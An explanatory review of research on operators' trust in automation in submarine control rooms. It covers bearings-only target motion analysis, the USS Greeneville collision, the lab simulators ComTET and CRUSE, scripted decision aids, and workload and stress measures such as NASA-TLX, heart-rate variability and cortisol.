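# Trust in AI and automation under stress: evidence from simulated submarine control rooms

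## What does a submarine control room do, and what does it mean to trust its automation?

In a submarine control room, a small team steers the submarine, monitors its surroundings and decides what it does next. Below periscope depth the team cannot see out, so it uses sensor data, mostly sound, to build a tactical picture, which is a shared estimate of where other vessels are, what they are and where they are heading. Any vessel or object that the sensors have detected is called a contact. Automation, meaning software or machinery that does work a person did or could do, already handles parts of this job. *All at Sea with User Interfaces*, a review of control-room work and displays by Fay, Stanton and Roberts, reports that new sensors produce more data and that navies want smaller crews, both of which could increase automation's share of the work. Researchers who study trust in automation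 ask when operators rely on it too much or too little, and how stress, tiredness and heavy workload affect their judgement of how much to rely on it.

### From a sound to a tactical picture

A submarine depends on staying hidden. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo, which gives a range but also reveals the sender. Passive sonar only listens, through arrays of underwater microphones, and gives a bearing, the direction a sound comes from. In *Go Deeper, Go Deeper*, a study of teams that track other vessels while submerged, Roberts, Stanton and Fay taught participants that the bearing is the only definite information they will get. They based their laboratory control room on an operational submarine, with nine stations. Two sonar operators and a sonar controller listen, two operators analyse motion, and one person each handles the periscope, the steering and the coordination of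 operations. The officer of the watch has the ninth station and leads the team as it builds a picture of the other vessels.

Suppose a trawler comes within sonar range. Each new set of readings appears as a line at the top of the sonar screen and pushes the older lines down, so a steady noise draws a trace down the display. The operator spots the trace, or hears the vessel in the headphones, and assigns it an identifier. The system then tracks the vessel's bearing automatically and sends it to other stations. Next, the operator classifies the contact by comparing the frequencies in its sound with a database. Another display isolates the beat of the propeller shaft, which is used to estimate speed. The estimate is the shaft's turns per minute divided by the turns per knot for that type of vessel. At 120 turns per minute, a ship that needs 10 turns per knot is travelling at 12 knots, and one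 that needs 20 is travelling at 6. A wrong classification therefore produces a wrong speed, and Fay and colleagues point out that the software does not check the operator's classification.

The bearings and the speed go to an operator who performs target motion analysis, which means inferring a contact's range, course and speed from a series of bearings. Each bearing appears on a chart as a straight line from the submarine's position at that moment. The operator lays a movable strip across these lines to represent one possible track. When every mark on the strip falls on its line, a column of dots beside the chart straightens, and the operator has a "solution". Several quite different tracks may fit equally well. The operator chooses one and shares it, and the trawler appears as a marker on the map that the rest of the team sees. The software moves the marker at the assumed course and speed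 until somebody changes the solution.

In track management, operators do this work continuously, following all the contacts on a display, classifying them and marking important events. Reports travel up the ranks, and Fay and colleagues note that each level combines and filters them before they reach the officer of the watch. By then the trawler is a symbol with a bearing, range, course and speed, though the team has directly measured only the bearing.

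### Why range is hard to find

The difficulty is geometrical. Write o(t) for the submarine's position at time t and p(t) for the contact's. The bearing is the direction of the line from o(t) to p(t). Now imagine a second contact on that same line but k times as far away:

p′(t) = o(t) + k · [p(t) − o(t)]

Suppose an imaginary contact is always on the same bearing as the real one but k times as far from the submarine. If the submarine and the real contact both hold a steady course and speed, the imaginary one does too, so the bearings cannot rule it out. Since k can be any positive number, there are infinitely many possible tracks, as Köse (2020) also notes in *Analysis of Genetic Algorithm on Bearings-Only Target Motion Analysis*. Only common sense about how fast ships travel narrows them down.

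For example, suppose a submarine heads north at 5 knots. One vessel starts 4 nautical miles due east of it and heads north at 8 knots, and another starts 8 nautical miles due east and heads north at 11 knots. For the next twenty minutes the two vessels have identical bearings from the submarine, ending at 76°. If the submarine then turns east at the same speed, twelve minutes later the nearer vessel bears 49° and the farther one 59°. The turn makes the two tracks distinguishable because a false track could keep matching the bearings only if it turned when the submarine did. Submariners call each stretch of steady course and speed a leg, and motion analysis needs at least two legs. *Analysis of performance criteria for optimization based bearing only target tracking algorithms* (2020) gives the general rule that the observer's motion must be at least one order more complex than the contact's.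 If the contact moves at constant velocity, the observer must therefore accelerate, for example by turning.

Even with a turn, small errors in the bearings can cause large errors in the estimated track. Köse simulated a contact 4,006 metres away that moved at 10 metres per second. With perfect bearings, an exhaustive search through candidate tracks returned 4,010 metres and the correct course and speed. With random errors of about half a degree, the best-fitting track was 8,820 metres away and moved at 25 metres per second. More computing power would not have helped, because the search had already found the track that fitted best. A solution from either a person or a program can fit the data well and still be badly wrong.

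An error in speed has a similar effect. In the example above, an operator who takes the nearer vessel's speed to be 11 knots instead of 8 puts it at twice its true distance. Fay and colleagues describe a real case, drawing on a 2016 report by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch. Sonar operators on a Royal Navy submarine classified the trawler Karen as a merchant ship, the team judged it to be farther away than it was, and the submarine damaged the trawler's nets. The equipment was working properly, but the team was overloaded and had no time to reassess the contact.

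### The Greeneville collision

A wrong tactical picture can kill people. On 9 February 2001, the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced beneath the Ehime Maru, a Japanese fishing and training ship, south of Oahu, Hawaii. Nine of the 35 people on the ship died. The *Marine Accident Brief* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs how the submarine's crew handled the contact.

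Sonar first detected the ship 71 minutes before the collision, about 20 nautical miles away and almost dead ahead. For more than 40 minutes its bearing hardly changed. A steady bearing can mean that a vessel is distant or that it is on a collision course. The sonar supervisor and the fire control technician, who performed the motion analysis, assumed that the ship was distant. They had little data to test this assumption because Greeneville had been running due north, apart from one short turn. After a series of fast manoeuvres to entertain 16 civilian visitors, the commanding officer hurried the submarine to periscope depth without holding the three-minute legs that Navy procedure required. The NTSB calculated that two such legs would have shifted the bearing by about 50°, compared with about 10° on the track the submarine actually followed. Less than a minute before the submarine reached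 periscope depth, the technician entered a range of 4,000 yards and the dots on the display began to line up. The true range was 2,510 yards. In the rush, the technician did not notice the figure he had entered or report the contact, although standing orders required him to report it. A brief periscope search then missed the ship.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was inadequate interaction and communication among the senior members of the team, which led to poor contact analysis and skipped procedures, together with the commanding officer's decision to order an emergency surfacing. *Collision between the U.S. Navy Submarine USS Greeneville and Japanese Motor Vessel*, a shorter official account by the NTSB, lists the crew's failure to manage the visitors as a contributing cause. Fay and colleagues put more weight on a broken screen that should have repeated the sonar display in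 the control room. The NTSB discusses that fault at length but leaves it out of the probable cause. It does not list excessive trust in automation among the causes either, but a senior officer told investigators that the crew trusted their captain and failed to speak up when they should have.

### Which steps automation can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and to what degree. The framework divides the process of turning raw data into action into four stages.

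| Stage | What the automation does | Control-room example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collects data or directs attention to them | Follows the bearing of a sound that an operator has marked |
| Analysing | Turns data into an estimate | Computes a range, course and speed that fit the bearings |
| Recommending | Proposes a judgement or an action | Suggests "fishing vessel", or a turn that would reveal the range |
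| Acting | Carries out the choice | Steers the turn |

Some of this automation is old, and some is still only proposed. Greeneville's fire control system displayed an automatic first solution for a new contact nine minutes before the collision. *Stochastic Control of Observer Trajectories in Bearings-only Tracking with Acoustic Signal Propagation* (2017) describes proposed software that estimates a contact's motion and uses the estimate to plan the submarine's own manoeuvres. It plans in short steps, because a long plan would depend too heavily on the first guess at the contact's position. The software is a decision aid if it recommends a turn and an officer decides whether to make it. If it were connected directly to the helm, it would make the turn itself.

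The degree of automation is how much of the whole task the automation does. It rises as the automation reaches later stages or does more within a stage. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, compared two degrees in a simulated air traffic control task with 204 students. The lower-degree version highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student had to work out whether they would come too close and intervene if so. The higher-degree version itself moved one of the aircraft. Both versions dealt with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six, so both had a reliability (the share of cases in which the automation is right) of 80%. Researchers can change the degree while holding reliability fixed, but if they change both at once, they cannot tell which altered the operators'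 behaviour.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, here the automation, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a recommendation or leaving a task to the software. They argue that beliefs about the automation shape this attitude, which shapes an intention, and that the person acts on the intention if circumstances permit, which they often do not. An operator may trust a classification aid but have no time to open it, or may doubt it but accept its answer because twenty other contacts are waiting.

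Trust and reliance are easy to confuse. Field (2019), in *Trust in Automation*, an industry study whose interviewees included nine submariners, observes that the literature often treats the two words as interchangeable, but then credits Lee and See with defining trust as a behaviour, a usage Lee and See warn against. The difference matters when reading an experiment, because the number of recommendations an operator accepts measures reliance, and it indicates trust only if nothing else pushed the operator to accept them.

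Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the automation can do in the situation at hand. Suppose a classification aid is right 95% of the time in the open ocean and 60% of the time near a busy coast. An operator with calibrated trust generally accepts its labels far from land and checks them against the sound near the coast. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the terms misuse and disuse for the two ways of getting this wrong. Misuse is over-reliance. For example, the aid labels a trawler near the coast "merchant ship", the operator accepts the label unchecked, and the trawler's estimated range comes out too long. Disuse is under-reliance, as when the aid correctly identifies a warship in the open ocean but the operator overrules it because they remember its mistakes near the coast.

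Trust can also match an aid's average capability but be wrong in each setting. An operator who trusts this aid moderately in both waters will over-rely on it near land and under-rely on it at sea. Such trust lacks what Lee and See call "resolution", which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. They use "functional specificity" for the related skill of trusting one function while doubting another. In a control room, an operator could accept the automatic bearing but question the range computed from it.

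Strictly speaking, overriding automation is disuse only if the automation would have made a good choice. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced British rail signallers working alongside route-setting software and treated the signallers' interventions as disuse. But a signaller who steps in just before the software makes a poor choice has judged it correctly. Identifying disuse therefore requires a record of which of the software's choices were good.

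### Stress, workload, fatigue and situation awareness

Experiments on trust usually also record the operator's workload or stress, terms that overlap in everyday speech. Workload is the demand of a task relative to the operator's capacity to meet it, so ten contacts may overwhelm a trainee but not a veteran. Stress is the physical and mental response to demands that a person feels are threatening or beyond their capacity. It can be severe even when workload is very low, as when a crew waits in silence while a warship passes overhead.

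*Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), an experiment in which people worked with software agents to identify targets, measured distress and workload with separate questionnaires. Changing how much the agents did on their own affected both, with an effect size of 0.21 for distress and 0.12 for workload on a scale from 0 to 1. A study that measured only workload would have missed the larger effect.

Griffiths and colleagues describe fatigue as a cumulative disinclination to make an effort, which can follow from heavy workload. It can also follow from long, uneventful work. In undersea threat detection, for example, operators search sonar images of the seabed for mines and similar objects, and *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) notes that they may inspect an entire dataset without finding a threat.

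Situation awareness is knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Fay and colleagues take this definition from the engineer Mica Endsley and argue that no single person in a control room has all of this knowledge, because it is spread across operators and displays. Situation awareness can fail when workload is low. The technician on Greeneville had tracked 20 to 30 contacts at a time on other occasions, but never had more than two or three that day and called the workload light. The work became rushed only in the last minutes, after the ship ahead had been on the display as a distant contact for most of an hour.

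## How is a control room rebuilt in a laboratory?

Investigators could reconstruct the Greeneville collision, but they could not rerun the approach with a different display, a larger team or a decision aid. Researchers use simulators to make such comparisons. A simulator also provides the true position of every contact, which no crew knows at sea, so researchers can measure how wrong a tactical picture is. Two groups, one British and one Australian, have built simulators for whole control-room teams. Most experiments on trust use smaller tasks, in which one person works at one screen with a decision aid.

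### Southampton's simulator

*The Command Team Experimental Test-bed Stage 1* (Roberts, Stanton and Fay, 2015) describes how the University of Southampton built its Command Team Experimental Test-bed (ComTET). The room measures 10 by 25 feet and copies the layout of the Royal Navy's Astute-class submarines, with one space for listening and another for compiling the tactical picture. The builders raised the floor to match a submarine's ceiling height and added lockers, a working loudspeaker system and mock air-conditioning. The internal walls can be moved, so later studies could seat the operators differently.

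Each workstation has two screens and a headset, and runs Dangerous Waters, a commercial naval warfare game in which several players can crew the same submarine. Southampton's version, which the Ministry of Defence also contributed to, leaves out the voice commands of the game's automatic crew. It supports several sonar stations and lets motion analysts work on several solutions at once.

The team's nine jobs form a hierarchy. The sonar controller checks the two sonar operators' work and decides which sounds count as contacts, and the operations officer checks the two motion analysts' work in the same way. A speed estimate therefore passes from a sonar operator through the sonar controller and then the operations officer to the analyst who needs it. The officer of the watch can order a turn, which the ship control operator makes, so the team's decisions affect which bearings it receives next.

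Roberts, Stanton and Parnell (2019), in *Optimising the design and functionality of submarine control rooms*, list three kinds of mission: returning to periscope depth, tracking another vessel while submerged, and working close to the shore. Each mission has a low-demand and a high-demand version. Inshore work is difficult in both versions because, as *Land Ahoy 2* explains, sound travels poorly in shallow water and sonar detects less.

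Ten webcams, two video cameras and two room microphones record the team, and software captures every transmission on five voice channels. The system also logs what each operator enters, so researchers can compare a motion analyst's solution with the contact's true track. They can record heart activity during a mission, and they test mental performance before and after it. They use transcripts of the team's speech to draw three networks showing who talks to whom, how the tasks depend on one another, and what information people use and pass on. Because the method treats people and machines as the same kind of node, researchers could in principle compare an ordinary team with one in which software has taken over a job. For *Investigating Temporal Implications of Information Transition*, researchers had four teams of eight return to periscope depth and measured how long information took to pass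 from a machine to a person, and from one person to the next.

### The Australian simulator

The University of Western Australia (UWA) and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group use the Control Room Use Simulation Environment (CRUSE). Michailovs, Pond and colleagues describe its first version in *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control*. It had six stations: two for sonar, two for motion analysis, one for the periscope's cameras and one for a track manager, who sets priorities and checks the others' work. None was for steering or commanding the submarine, so CRUSE concentrates on how a team builds the picture, whereas ComTET also includes what the team does with it.

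The experimenters mainly varied how much information the consoles shared. In the low-integration version, a contact's bearing appeared on the sonar console but not on the motion analyst's, so the analyst had to ask for it. In the high-integration version, each console showed the information its operator needed, regardless of who had produced it. *Team Performance in a Simulated Maritime Control Room* used a similar comparison with sixteen teams of six novices. Half the teams had high integration throughout and half had low. Each team worked for an hour in each of two console layouts, so the researchers could compare each team with itself across layouts.

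CRUSE can raise and lower demand within a single session. In one 27-minute scenario, the number of contacts climbs to eight and falls back three times. Operators rate their workload about once a minute and answer questions about the situation at six points, so the researchers can compare the same people in busy and quiet periods.

To score a team, Michailovs and colleagues calculate a "tactical picture error". They take the distance between each contact's estimated and true positions at each moment, add a penalty for late solutions, and weight the result by the contact's priority. The priority is the product of four numbers:

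weight = classification × range × course × behaviour

| Feature | Counts as 1 | Counts as 2 | Counts as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Merchant ship | Fishing vessel | Warship |
| Range | Over 10,000 yards | 5,000 to 10,000 yards | Under 5,000 yards |
| Course | Moving away | Closing | |
| Behaviour | Steady | Changing course | |

A distant merchant ship moving steadily away has a weight of 1. A warship closing from 4,000 yards and repeatedly changing course has a weight of 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36, so a 500-yard error in its position counts 36 times as much as the same error for the merchant ship. The weights reflect a judgement about what matters in battle as well as in navigation. A merchant ship closing on a steady course at 4,000 yards has a weight of only 6, half that of a fishing vessel in the same place, though either could collide with the submarine. The penalty for lateness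 matters because a motion analyst can usually improve a solution by waiting for another leg.

Later versions used five people. In *Sharing imagery and analysis tools in a simulated submarine control room* (2024), for example, Michailovs, Howard and colleagues ran simulated patrols with eighteen teams to test what happens when everyone can see the periscope's pictures. UWA's *Psychology research powers high-stakes performance* (2024) describes the university's control room as a medium-fidelity simulation, which broadly represents what submariners do without copying every detail.

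### Southampton's fidelity check

A simulator can be more faithful to a real control room in some ways than in others. Physical fidelity is whether the room and equipment look and feel right. Task fidelity is whether people do the same jobs, and psychological fidelity is whether they experience the same mental demands, including stress and fear.

In *Assessing Sonar and Target Motion Analysis Stations in a Submarine Control Room*, Fay, Stanton and Roberts checked ComTET's versions of these stations against Talisman, a Royal Navy trainer at HMS Drake. Over three days they interviewed five submariners, who had spent an average of 856 days at sea, and watched crews train. The submariners explained their jobs, sketched their screens from memory and described what each part was for. The researchers turned these accounts into five-level diagrams, from a station's purpose at the top to its physical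 parts at the bottom, and compared them with diagrams of ComTET.

The motion analysis stations in ComTET and Talisman had the same purposes and the same nine general functions, such as creating, refining, merging and removing solutions. The sonar stations in both were mainly used to detect, classify and track contacts. The screens were less alike, especially for motion analysis, where Talisman's software could do much more. Fay and colleagues concluded that ComTET had high task fidelity and medium physical fidelity.

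Unlike ComTET, Talisman limits how many bearings operators can listen to at once, which affects their workload because they have to decide where to direct their attention. Talisman's operators described success as avoiding errors and following drills, while ComTET's diagrams gave operators goals, such as the safety of the submarine, that senior staff handle at Talisman.

The comparison supports the claim that people in ComTET do recognisable sonar and motion-analysis work. However, it covered only those two kinds of station, and it compared descriptions of the work rather than people's performance or anxiety. Fay and colleagues expect ComTET results to resemble those from Talisman, but they did not run the same experiment in both.

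### Why novices fill the seats

Serving crews are hard to recruit, their time is expensive, and security rules restrict what researchers can publish about them. Southampton therefore designed ComTET so that people with no maritime experience could learn to use it in a day. In the 2015 version, trainees took six one-hour tutorials covering their own station, how to pass information, and how each job served the team. The 2019 overview describes eight hours of training and ten teams of eight for each study, including one team of serving submariners. By then more than 350 people had taken part. CRUSE's novice sessions fit into one nine-hour day.

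A team experiment needs many people because the strength of its results depends on the number of teams. Members' results aren't independent, since poor information sharing in a team affects all eight of them. Eighty recruits make only ten teams, and recruiting that many working submariners to test every new layout would be impractical.

There is little evidence that trained novices behave like submariners. In Roberts and colleagues' pilot, students with a day's training and submariners with none both completed every scenario, and the experimenters thought the two groups performed about equally well. But they judged this by observation, and the submariners had helped design the simulator. The first CRUSE study also included one team of six experts from the naval base HMAS Stirling. Testing one team can show that experts can use a simulator, but not how much expert teams differ.

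Novices may also differ from experts in how much they trust automation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, note that people rely on automation more when they trust it more than their own ability to do the task. Someone who has just learned sonar has less reason for self-confidence than someone with 856 days at sea, and might therefore accept advice that the more experienced operator would question.

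### One operator and one screen

An operator in a team may accept a wrong classification because they trust the software, defer to a superior or are distracted by a conversation. A task for one person removes the last two causes. It also yields one result per participant instead of one per team, which makes small differences easier to detect. However, it leaves out teammates who could catch the mistake.

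In simulated submarine track management, one participant handles all the contacts and marks events such as a contact's closest approach to the submarine. The experimenter can automate some of this work and later make the automation fail, to see how well the participant takes over. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group paid UWA A$82,087 for a 2016–17 project, *Automated track motion analysis to aid the submarine Track Manager*, on operators' trust in such automation and their reliance on it.

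Accepting or rejecting advice is easy to study in a task where participants choose uncrewed vehicles for missions, although this is not a submarine task. In Gegoff and colleagues' version, a map shows two vehicles and a search area. The vehicles differ in how soon they will arrive, how easily others can discover them and how much fuel they will use, and lower numbers are better. Each mission weights these three qualities differently. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as thunderstorms, which matter only if they lie on a vehicle's path. A decision aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and offers the other as Plan B, and the participant has 60 seconds to choose.

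Suppose arrival time and discoverability each have a weight of 45% and fuel has 10%. Vehicle 1 is harder to discover, and vehicle 2 uses less fuel. Vehicle 1 would arrive in 30 minutes and vehicle 2 in 36, but a storm on vehicle 1's path adds 10 minutes. Vehicle 2 is therefore the right choice, because it is better on time and fuel, which together have 55% of the weight. If the Recommender leaves out the storm, it wrongly proposes vehicle 1. If it counts the storm as an 8-minute delay, its figures are wrong but it still proposes vehicle 2. Participants must choose a plan and state whether the Recommender's information is accurate, which helps distinguish people who understand the advice from people who guess well.

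Gegoff and colleagues tested 193 people in sessions of two and a half hours. Participants watched a video and did 20 practice missions by hand, then learned about the Recommender and completed 120 missions with it. The researchers acknowledge that 20 practice missions were too few to compare aided and unaided performance fairly. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* gave 142 students 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without, to separate the effect of the advice from that of the other information on the screen.

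Small changes to the task let experimenters study different kinds of pressure. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) used 200 missions and allowed 25 seconds for each. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) labelled some missions high-risk and cut participants' bonus pay more for mistakes on those, a real consequence but, at a few dollars, a mild one compared with danger.

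### A sonar game with an all-knowing assistant

In *An underwater passive acoustic serious game to research empathetic artificial intelligence*, Facino, Vladescu and colleagues describe a single-player game from the University of Bath and the defence company Thales. They considered Dangerous Waters too complex and too slow to learn for studies of specific emotional responses. In their game, the player hunts for "poachers" whose submarines threaten whales with active sonar. The player steers a listening beam, compares sounds through headphones and on a frequency display, and decides whether to apprehend a target.

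The sounds come from recordings of ships and marine life, which the designers alter with a physics-based model of how sound travels through water. The player's submarine stays still, so the player cannot turn it to work out how far away a contact is. The game is therefore better suited to studying how people identify sounds than how they locate contacts. A countdown with flashing red lights adds pressure.

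The AI assistant is an "oracle", meaning it has complete information about the game. The designers deliberately make its answers worse and decide in advance how confident it will appear. For example, it might appear less confident when two vessels cross paths, because their sounds overlap. Facino and colleagues call an AI assistant "empathetic" if it uses signals from the operator's body to change the kind of help it gives.

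When they described the game in 2024, it was still a prototype without that feature, and they reported no experimental results. They planned to test at least 60 people with no AI, a neutral AI and an empathetic AI, each at low and high demand. They hypothesize that empathy will build trust and reduce mental load. The experiment would also need to check whether people still reject the assistant's wrong answers, because empathy could increase trust without making the assistant more accurate.

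### Why experimenters script the AI

The Recommender in the vehicle task is also scripted. The experimenters decide which missions it will get wrong and whether it will overlook a condition, miscalculate its effect, or both. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* describes a similar approach outside the submarine setting. In this multitasking test, automation can take over individual tasks and performs them at a reliability that the experimenter sets in a file.

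Scripting lets researchers know whether each piece of advice was right, so they can count acceptance of bad advice as misuse and rejection of good advice as disuse. It also lets them change reliability while keeping almost everything else the same. Gegoff and colleagues gave some participants a Recommender that was 65% reliable and others one that was 90% reliable. Of the 120 missions, 90 were identical for both groups and 20 differed only in whether the Recommender was right. The other ten were unique to each group and kept the overall difficulty equal. If the two groups trusted the Recommender equally, their trust would be badly calibrated, and differences between the missions could not easily explain why.

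A real sonar classifier would make it harder to judge whether an operator trusted the system too much. The classifier would probably fail most often on faint or overlapping sounds, which people also find difficult, so an operator who accepted a wrong answer might have checked carefully and still been unable to hear the difference.

Researchers also need the aid to fail often enough for them to study its errors. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* set reliability at 75%, which is above the roughly 70% at which people become more likely to rely on automation, but low enough to produce 50 errors in 200 missions. UWA's Shayne Loft, who works on both the vehicle task and CRUSE, points out that some aviation automation works 99.9% of the time. At that rate, a participant would see an average of one error in every 1,000 missions.

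Researchers who script the automation can still define its "reliability" differently. For Tatasciore and colleagues, 80% reliability meant that the Recommender proposed the right vehicle on 80% of missions. Gegoff and colleagues counted a mission as reliable only if the supporting information was accurate too. Their 65% version therefore proposed the right vehicle on more than 65% of missions, so a participant who accepted its advice more than 65% of the time was not necessarily over-relying on it.

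## How is stress measured while people work?

Researchers infer an operator's stress from what the operator reports, how their body reacts and how much attention they have to spare, because they can't set stress as precisely as they can set how often a decision aid fails. Some standard instruments measure workload instead of stress, and many bodily signals also change when a person talks or stands up.

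### Rating a task afterwards

The most commonly used workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, by Hart and Staveland, describes the 16 experiments it is based on, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation. Participants rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. On the performance scale, a higher number means a worse result.

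Participants also see all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they choose it, from 0 to 5. The manual from NASA multiplies each rating (r) by its weight (w), adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights:

workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Suppose a motion analyst gives these answers after a busy mission:

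| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 990, so the workload score is 66. Some researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which here gives 52, because the low rating for physical demand now counts. Scores from the two methods are not interchangeable. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues criticise the original weighting in *Weight watchers* (2021). One difficulty is that a participant who thinks two scales matter equally still has to choose between them. Anyone who chooses consistently ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, however close the scales are in importance.

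A high workload score is weak evidence of stress. An earlier version of the questionnaire had separate scales for stress and fatigue, but NASA's researchers found that stress overlapped with frustration and that fatigue was irrelevant to workload. In the example, frustration accounts for only 50 of the 990 points, so the analyst could score high while feeling quite calm.

Operators usually complete the NASA-TLX after a mission, because its six ratings take too long to complete during it. NASA reports that little information was lost when people rated a task later while watching a replay. Without a replay, one score covers both the quiet and frantic parts of a mission. *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* (2026) adds that such a score may partly reflect fatigue or how harshly people judge themselves.

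### Measuring distress separately

The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire is closer to a measure of stress. In *Fundamental dimensions of subjective state in performance settings*, Matthews, Campbell and colleagues identified three dimensions of how people feel while performing a task: engagement, distress and worry. According to *Profiling Task Stress With The Dundee State Questionnaire*, the full questionnaire divides these into 11 narrower factors. *Metacognition, Hardiness, and Grit as Resilience Factors in Unmanned Aerial Systems* used a 21-item version in a simulation of uncrewed aircraft. That version includes "I was determined to succeed" for engagement, "I felt tense" for distress and "I reflected about myself" for worry. Researchers often give the questionnaire before and after a task and analyse the change.

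Two experiments outside the submarine setting show that distress does not always match how demanding a task is. Matthews and Campbell (1999), in *Individual Differences in Stress Response and Working Memory*, had 112 people do the same demanding memory task on four occasions. The task raised their distress, but the rise tended to shrink with repetition. *The Effects of Stress on Tourniquet Application and CPR Performance* compared first responders with members of the public in calm and stressful conditions. Distress rose above its starting level in both conditions but was no higher in the stressful one, where engagement was higher and worry was lower. The first responders also reported much less distress than the public, with average scores of 0.08 and 0.94 respectively. A simulated mission that distresses students may therefore not distress submariners.

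A person's reaction to a demand depends partly on whether they see it as a challenge or a threat. *Stress responses in high-fidelity simulation among anesthesiology students* links this judgement to the engagement scale. Distress can also rise without danger. In *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task* (2026), it rose after people did laboratory tasks that involved judging their own heart rates. Some of the distress in a simulated control room may likewise come from being tested.

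### Ratings and second tasks during the work

Shorter ratings can track changes within a mission. In *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, a tone and a light prompt the operator to rate their workload from 1 to 10. The experimenter sets the interval, such as every 30 seconds, and the operator has 10 seconds to answer. Its designers call this method imperfect. Each prompt interrupts the work a little, and ratings are missing when the operator is too busy to answer, which is when they matter most.

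Performance on the main task is a poor substitute for these ratings, because people can often maintain their performance by trying harder. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) found that measures of workload and performance could diverge in nuclear control-room simulations. Researchers therefore sometimes add a secondary task, such as a detection response task, in which the operator responds to a simple signal that recurs throughout the mission. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main work takes up most of the operator's attention.

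Michailovs and colleagues added this task to their second CRUSE experiment, which had sixteen teams of five novices. The task detected a difference in workload between consoles that shared more information and consoles that shared less. Some differences in self-rated workload from the first experiment did not reappear, but the researchers had also changed the consoles, so it is unclear whether the ratings were unreliable or the new consoles had different effects.

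A secondary task also adds to the workload it measures. An operator might neglect the sonar display to answer its signals quickly, or ignore them because a contact is close. Even a clear result shows only how much attention the operator had left over, not whether the operator was absorbed in the work or frightened.

### What heartbeats can show

A resting heart tends to speed up as a person breathes in and slow down as they breathe out, because the nerve signals that slow it vary with each breath. During stress or mental effort these signals usually weaken, so the heart beats faster and the gaps between beats vary less. Researchers record heartbeats with an electrocardiogram (ECG), which detects the heart's electrical activity through electrodes or a chest strap.

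One common measure of heart-rate variability is the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD). If d is the difference between one interval and the next, and there are n differences, then:

RMSSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

Suppose four successive intervals last 800, 810, 790 and 805 milliseconds. The differences are 10, −20 and 15. Their squares are 100, 400 and 225, which average 241.7, and the square root of that is about 15.5 milliseconds.

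These four intervals illustrate the calculation but are too few to tell us much about the person. They last only 3.2 seconds, roughly the length of one breath, so the result depends on whether the person was breathing in or out. A single recording error can also change the result greatly. If the equipment recorded the last interval as 905 milliseconds instead of 805, the RMSSD would jump to about 68.

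In *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload*, Dias, Michael and colleagues (2026) calculated the measure over two-minute windows, starting a new one every minute. They discarded any window with fewer than 50 usable beats or too many suspicious jumps between intervals. At 75 beats per minute, two minutes contain about 150 beats, so one error distorts the result much less than it would in a shorter window. However, a two-minute window can obscure a scare that lasts only a few seconds.

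### Sweat, hormones and eyes

Skin conductance is how easily a small electric current passes across the skin, usually measured on the hand. Sweat makes the skin conduct better, and the nerves that control sweating become more active under stress. The signal changes within seconds, which makes it useful for measuring responses to sudden events such as an alarm. It also responds to heat, movement and excitement, so it indicates arousal but not whether the person finds the situation threatening.

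The body releases the hormone cortisol during stress, and researchers usually measure it in saliva. A few samples can show whether a whole mission was stressful, but they could not separate the three busy periods in CRUSE's 27-minute scenario because cortisol rises slowly, often peaking 20 minutes or more after a stressful event begins. Cortisol also follows a daily rhythm, with high levels in the morning, so researchers would need to allow for the time of day when comparing teams tested at different times.

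Eye trackers record where people look, how often they blink and how wide their pupils are. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also in dim light. Blinking depends on the type of work as well as the amount. Charles and Nixon (2017) found in *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load* that people blinked less during visually demanding tasks, and even less when those tasks became harder. A sonar operator who watches a screen might therefore blink less than an officer who mainly listens to reports, even if both have the same overall workload.

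### Workload in Southampton's control room

A ComTET study of workload and situation awareness at Southampton combined several of these measures. Ten teams of eight completed three missions, each at a lower and a higher level of demand. The researchers collected NASA-TLX ratings and ECGs, used a second task to test spare mental capacity, and assessed what the operators knew about the situation. In the preliminary results, workload varied with both the type of mission and its level of demand, but that doesn't establish that the harder missions caused distress.

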